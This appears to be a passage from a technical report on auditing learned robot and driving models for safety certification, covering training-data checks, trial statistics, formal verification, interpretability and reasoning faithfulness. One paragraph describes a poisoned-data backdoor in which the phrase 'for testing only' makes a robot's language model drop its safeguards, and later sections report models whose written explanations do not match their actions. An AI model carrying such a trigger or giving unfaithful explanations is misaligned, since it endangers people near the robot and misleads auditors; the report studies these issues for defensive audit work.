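| ISO 13849 and ISO 10218 | No specific duties | No specific duties |
| Machinery Regulation | A general description, where sensor data control safety-related operations | No separate duty |
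| ISO 26262 | Little that is specific to learned models | General rules for supplied or reused software |
| ISO 21448 | Guidance on machine learning | No separate duty |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Detailed requirements for the whole life of a dataset | Same aims, but the carmaker may lack the data |
| UL 4600 | An argument that the data suit the intended use | An argument that the component suits the intended use |
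| UN rules on automated driving | Mainly through the safety case | Mainly through the safety case |

For a robot cell with a separate protective stop, the rules hardly favor either kind of model. They may even make a generalist more attractive, because a factory can fine-tune it for a new part without changing the certified scanner and controller. The factory still has to repeat its risk assessment, since the new part might be heavier or sharper. If the change creates a hazard that the original maker did not plan for and that requires altering the safety controls, the factory may have to take on the maker's legal duties.

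Where safety depends on the model's own behaviour, a narrow model has the practical advantage of fully documented data. The advantage is largest under ISO/PAS 8800 and could grow in factories when the Commission adds its data requirements in 2028. But a carmaker using a narrow model still has to show that the model can cope with situations its data don't cover.

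## What auditors can check in each kind of model

The rules for cars, machines and medical devices mostly leave it to the maker to show that a learned model is good enough. Someone outside the development team then has to check the evidence, such as a notified body, the assessor of a safety case or an engineer at the hospital that buys the robot. These auditors can inspect the training data, test the robot's behaviour, ask for mathematical proofs about the network, study its internal activity, and go through the records of changes and incidents. The kind of model affects how much each check can reveal:

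| Check | Narrow model | Fine-tuned generalist | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The maker can usually list all of it | The maker can list its own data, but seldom the backbone's | The teacher's data matter as well as the student's |
| Behaviour | Few tasks and scenes to test | The same work per task, and usually more tasks | Depends on the student's range of tasks |
| Formal proof | Feasible for small networks with few inputs | Out of reach for the whole model | Usually out of reach with camera images |
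| Internals | Few published results | Several studies, with mixed results | Same methods, plus comparison with the teacher |
| Changes and incidents | One version history | The maker's history and the supplier's | The student's history and the teacher's |

### Training data

One person could watch every demonstration from the first suturing trial in a working day, because they total about six hours. Watching the roughly 10,000 hours that π0's developers recorded for pretraining would take about five years full-time. That excludes the public robot data and the web images and text used to train π0's backbone. Li and colleagues report that one public collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. They warn that VLAs typically learn from demonstrations of varied and possibly unvetted origin.

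Full access doesn't reveal every problem. For example, a policy may learn to use a mark on the practice pad as a shortcut. The mark looks harmless in each recording, so an auditor would notice the problem only by checking what stays the same across the whole dataset. That check is practical for 1,890 demonstrations but much harder for a million.

The device maker often can't check what a purchased backbone was trained on, because robot developers rarely have access to the original training data. Sinha and colleagues point out that this lack of access also makes it harder for a robot to recognise unfamiliar situations. With a narrow model, an engineer can compare a new camera image with all the training images and stop the robot if none are similar. It is unclear what would count as unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet.

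Sinha's paper also gives an example of a hidden trigger. Someone plants training text in which the phrase "for testing only" keeps appearing beside instructions to suppress safety behaviour. A robot built on the resulting language model later drops its safeguards when a command contains those words. A company that can't search the training text has to find the trigger by testing, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases.

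A maker that receives the backbone's weights can still run its own tests and record a checksum, a short code that changes if any weight does. It relies on the supplier to say where the training data came from, how the supplier filtered it, whether other models generated any of it, and which failures the supplier knows about. A medical device maker that treats the backbone as software of unknown provenance must control the backbone's risks, but that classification doesn't entitle it to this information.

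A distilled student's training examples may look harmless even if the teacher is not, as in the experiments on subliminal learning in language models. An auditor therefore needs to know the teacher's identity, version and training history, and whether teacher and student started from the same weights.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance 5%:

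(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a company needs about 30,000 sutures without a tear to show that a robot tears tissue in fewer than 1 suture in 10,000. At three minutes each, that is 1,500 hours, or two months of continuous suturing. If one tear occurs, the company needs about 47,000 sutures in total. The two suturing studies tested each model on 10 or 20 sutures.

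Auditors can choose which failures to count. Sinha and colleagues recommend measuring failures of different severity separately, so a missed grasp doesn't have to count against a surgical robot that has torn no tissue.

A wider range of tasks and scenes multiplies the work. Suppose a factory robot does 10 tasks in 5 kinds of scene. If the company spreads 30,000 clean trials across all 50 combinations in proportion to their use, it has a bound on the average failure rate, but an average can hide a bad case. A combination that makes up 1% of the work could fail once in every 100 attempts and add only 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the average. A separate bound for each combination takes 50 × 30,000 = 1.5 million trials. To be 95% confident that all 50 bounds hold at once, the company needs more trials of each:

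n ≈ ln(50 / 0.05) / 0.0001 ≈ 69,000

That comes to about 3.5 million trials. Even one task has 128 combinations if each of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus is either present or absent. An auditor can't safely skip the combinations, because Fei's team found that pairs of changes hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than expected from their separate effects.

The amount of testing needed depends more on how people use the robot than on its model. A fine-tuned π0 that does one task at the press of a button needs as many trials as ACT would for the same task. If staff can give it any instruction, the auditor can't list every case and can test only a sample of likely and dangerous ones.

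An updated model can't simply inherit the old version's trials. Let d be the share of trials in which the new version would do anything different. In the other trials it behaves exactly as before, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

Engineers could estimate d without moving a robot, by feeding recorded trials to both versions. If the two gave identical outputs throughout 30,000 trials, the rule of three would put d below about 1 in 10,000. But further training usually changes almost every output slightly, which makes d close to 1 and the bound useless. The old trials can still help engineers choose what to test, but they no longer count towards the 30,000. A student model has the same problem, because it only approximates the teacher's outputs.

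A predetermined change control plan can specify the tests in advance, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to support a statistical claim. A company that updates a narrow model repeats those trials for one task, while a company that replaces a generalist's backbone may have to repeat them for every task built on the old one.

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. Sinha and colleagues argue that safety cases will have to rely on it heavily, because testing for danger in the real world is dangerous, slow and expensive. They call the statistics of combining many imperfect simulated trials with a few real ones a central challenge. Peng's team found almost no correlation between simulated and real rates of rule-breaking, so 30,000 simulated trials without a violation could be very weak evidence that a robot will follow the rules in the real world.

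### What formal proofs have covered

A formal proof can cover every input within a stated range, while a test covers only the situations someone tried. Much of the research on such proofs for neural networks began with ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. For example, a network must never indicate that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

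Researchers led by Guy Katz published the requirements in 2017. Some proofs took seconds, some took days and some never finished. The annual competition for verification tools now allows 116 seconds for each proof, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

The best tools calculate the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer, and split the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide. A tiny network shows why splitting helps. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output:

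y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each term can reach 1, so adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2. But the two terms can't both be positive. If the tool treats negative and positive x as separate cases, one term is zero in each case, so it can prove that y ≤ 1. However, ACAS Xu's 300 neurons could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a tool needs ranges tight enough to rule out most of them in groups.

These are some of the problems in the 2026 competition:

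| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Safe advice throughout a range of flight conditions |
| Simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays safe from every state that its safety certificate covers |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| Indoor robot cameras | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Same label after tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
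| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving that the requirement held in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The same tool won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Between the two years, the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24, and VGG16 and the image transformers moved into it from a secondary track. But VGG16 was the largest network in the competition both times.

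π0 has about 24 times as many parameters as VGG16. ACT has fewer than VGG16, so its size alone doesn't rule out a proof. But ACT is a transformer, and the transformers in the table have only two or three layers and are hundreds of times smaller. The designers of that benchmark deliberately shrank them because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. Shi's distilled student is slightly larger than VGG16. A narrow vision model can therefore be beyond today's tools too.

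Even with better tools, someone would still have to write down what to prove. "The label stays the same" is easy to state, but a surgeon might want the needle to enter within 1 mm of the target in any image of a wound, and no formula defines that set of images. The camera movements in the competition are also tiny. A camera knocked 1 cm out of place moves a thousand times as far as the 0.01 mm in the table. Because each action changes what the robot sees next, a proof about a whole suture would have to include the physics of thread and tissue. The simple control systems include their own physics, but they involve at most six numbers.

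Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this may make it less accurate. One network in the competition was trained to classify small photographs correctly even when each pixel changed by up to 2/255. It classified 83.5% of them correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any such change. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, it classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove this for 35.5%.

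Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, and one from the winner. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, had none. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An auditor should ask for a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs one day.

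For now, proofs are more useful for small components around a policy than for the policy itself. A controller that limits the arm's speed based on a few measurements could be simple enough to verify, and the proof would hold whether the arm ran ACT or π0.

### Looking inside the network

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied the internal activity of five VLAs and ACT in more than 420,000 runs, nearly all in simulation. They used activity in each VLA's later layers to identify the type of instruction it had received, with more than 99% accuracy. Yet the instruction often had little effect on what the robot did. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. So an auditor who finds a safety rule represented inside a network can't assume that the rule affects the robot's actions.

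The researchers then recorded the network's activity during one task and copied it into the network during another. The robot's movements matched the recorded task instead of the current one 99.6% of the time with π0.5, 57.0% with GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% with SmolVLA. These rates exclude moments when the movement resembled both tasks about equally.

On a real arm, Grant and colleagues also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the copied activity, π0.5 reached for the old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. Without it, the arm went to the object's new position. So π0.5 can use visual input, but the part that generates motion seems to store locations on the table more than a general representation of the task. Grant and colleagues think this explains why small changes of position cause so many failures in stress tests.

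Copying activity had no effect on ACT, so the experiment can't show whether a narrow model stores positions in the same way. A cruder test, hiding one part of ACT's camera image, cut its success from 100% to 10% on passing a cube between two arms and from 78% to 20% on an insertion task. An auditor could run that test on any model without access to its weights.

Grant's team also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders to look for separate features in the VLAs' activity. Accurate reconstruction of the activity was weak evidence that the features captured what the robot needed for its task. One set reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity, but running the robot on the reconstruction cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. That set averaged the activity over all 50 steps of an action chunk, which blurred together reaching for an object, handling it and finishing. Switching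 off single features often had no effect, probably because several features carried the same information. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that a robot can succeed at a task without any transferable understanding of it, so auditors shouldn't expect its features to be cleanly separated.

Some features do control behaviour, however. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) treats a feature as a small group of numbers, because something like a position in space takes three. The researchers looked for the fewest features they had to edit to make a VLA reach for a different object. In a late layer, editing one feature had 99.7% of the effect of replacing all the activity at the same point. In an earlier layer that processed the camera image, they needed about 20 features to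 get 84.6% of the effect. Ordinary sparse autoencoders reached 97.3% there but needed about 36 features.

Auditors can use these methods to investigate a behaviour that someone has already described, but not yet to show that no dangerous behaviour remains. In language models, a single feature gave early warning of emergent misalignment, but the robot studies here don't identify a similar feature for dangerous motion. Although a narrow model has fewer behaviours to look for, nobody has shown that its internal activity is easier to interpret.

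### Whether stated reasons match actions

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act. This may make them simpler to audit, but *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a "faithfulness gap" between the plan such a model writes and the result of its movements. LaViPlan's descriptions of roadworks, for instance, got worse as its driving paths improved.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models. For 200 driving scenes, a person compared the models' explanations from before and after reinforcement learning. The planned path often improved even when the explanation was no better or was worse.

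They also worked out what an auditor can learn from the text alone. Each link in the reasoning gets a score R of 1 if its two ends agree and 0 if they don't:

F = R(scene, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, decision) × R(decision, path) × R(justification, path)

If the path depends on the reasoning and the scores are accurate, F is always 1. But F can also be 1 when the model chooses its path in some other way and writes a plausible explanation to match, so consistency doesn't prove that the explanation is honest.

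A stronger test is to change the explanation and see whether the action changes. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with one driving model and one robot arm model. In one driving scene, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to go because the light for traffic going straight was green, although its own left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning, the model planned to slow to a stop.

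They then trained a separate model to detect faulty reasoning as Alpamayo wrote it and steer Alpamayo towards better reasoning. An AI judge had rated 75.9% of 730 explanations correct, and steering raised this to 90.0%. It also cut the collision rate by 30.4% on 300 difficult simulated drives. With DeepThinkVLA, the robot arm model, steering raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but hardly improved the robot's performance on its tasks.

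Explanations therefore affected the driving model's actions much more than the arm's. A company that wants to use written reasons as evidence should test its own model this way, and again after each update. The detector would also need a second check because, although it caught 86.4% of Alpamayo's faulty explanations, about a quarter of its alarms were false.

ACT doesn't output explanations for its actions, so an auditor has less to read and is less likely to be misled. In the suturing system, a log of the text commands sent to ACT would show the intended actions, but the auditor would still have to test whether the arm follows the commands.

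### Changes and incidents

After an accident, investigators need the model's exact weights, camera images, joint positions and instruction to reproduce what it did. With π0 they also need the random noise from which it generated each motion. ACT normally has no random step when it runs. The software also matters because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different systems. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues specified exact software versions for checking counterexamples.

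The version record for a narrow model covers its data, training code, settings and weights. The record for a fine-tuned generalist also covers the backbone and each earlier stage of training, and the record for a student model also covers its teacher. If a supplier releases a new backbone, a maker that holds the old weights can keep using them, but it may miss fixes for faults that other customers have found. If the model runs on the supplier's server, the maker should record which version produced each output. It can also send the same test images every day and investigate if the outputs change.

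Finding the cause of a failure often takes an experiment. Barreiros's team could trace their robots' stalling to idle frames only because they could retrain the model without those frames. A company that had bought the model could not have retrained it this way.

With access to the data, investigators can now search it more precisely. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* traced a VLA's ability to recover from failed attempts to less than 1.4% of its fine-tuning data, measured in tokens. When the researchers left that part out of training, the robot no longer recovered. An investigator could use the same method to look for the source of a dangerous habit. The result also shows a risk in cleaning up datasets, since deleting untidy recordings could remove the few that teach a robot to recover. However, the researchers traced only one behaviour, and only within the fine-tuning data, not the backbone's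 original training.

### Many audits or one shared fault

A hospital with 20 narrow models has 20 datasets, 20 version histories and 20 sets of trials to check. If it used one backbone for all 20 tasks, an auditor could examine the shared part once, but each task would still need its own 30,000 trials to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

Sharing also changes how faults are spread across products. Suppose 100 products each have a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one product has one is:

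1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If 100 products each have an independent 1% chance of being faulty, it is almost impossible for all 100 to be faulty. If the only source of faults is a backbone they all share, there is a 99% chance that none is faulty and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number of faulty products is one in both cases, but a hospital system could cope with one faulty robot more easily than with the loss of every robot on the same day.

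A shared fault may be discovered sooner, though. If it causes a failure once in 100,000 runs and each product does 1,000 runs a month, the 100 products together will produce about one failure a month. A single product would take more than eight years on average to produce one. The companies benefit only if they report failures to one another or to the backbone's supplier, and if someone recognises that failures in different products share a cause.

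Narrow models can share faults too. All the models in the Toyota trials used CLIP's image encoder, and separate companies may train on the same public data or use the same software. To contain a shared fault, a regulator must know which products include the faulty part, but public summaries may omit shared components, as Aidoc's first ones did. A model distilled from a faulty teacher model would be even easier to miss if its maker recorded only the weights that run on the robot.
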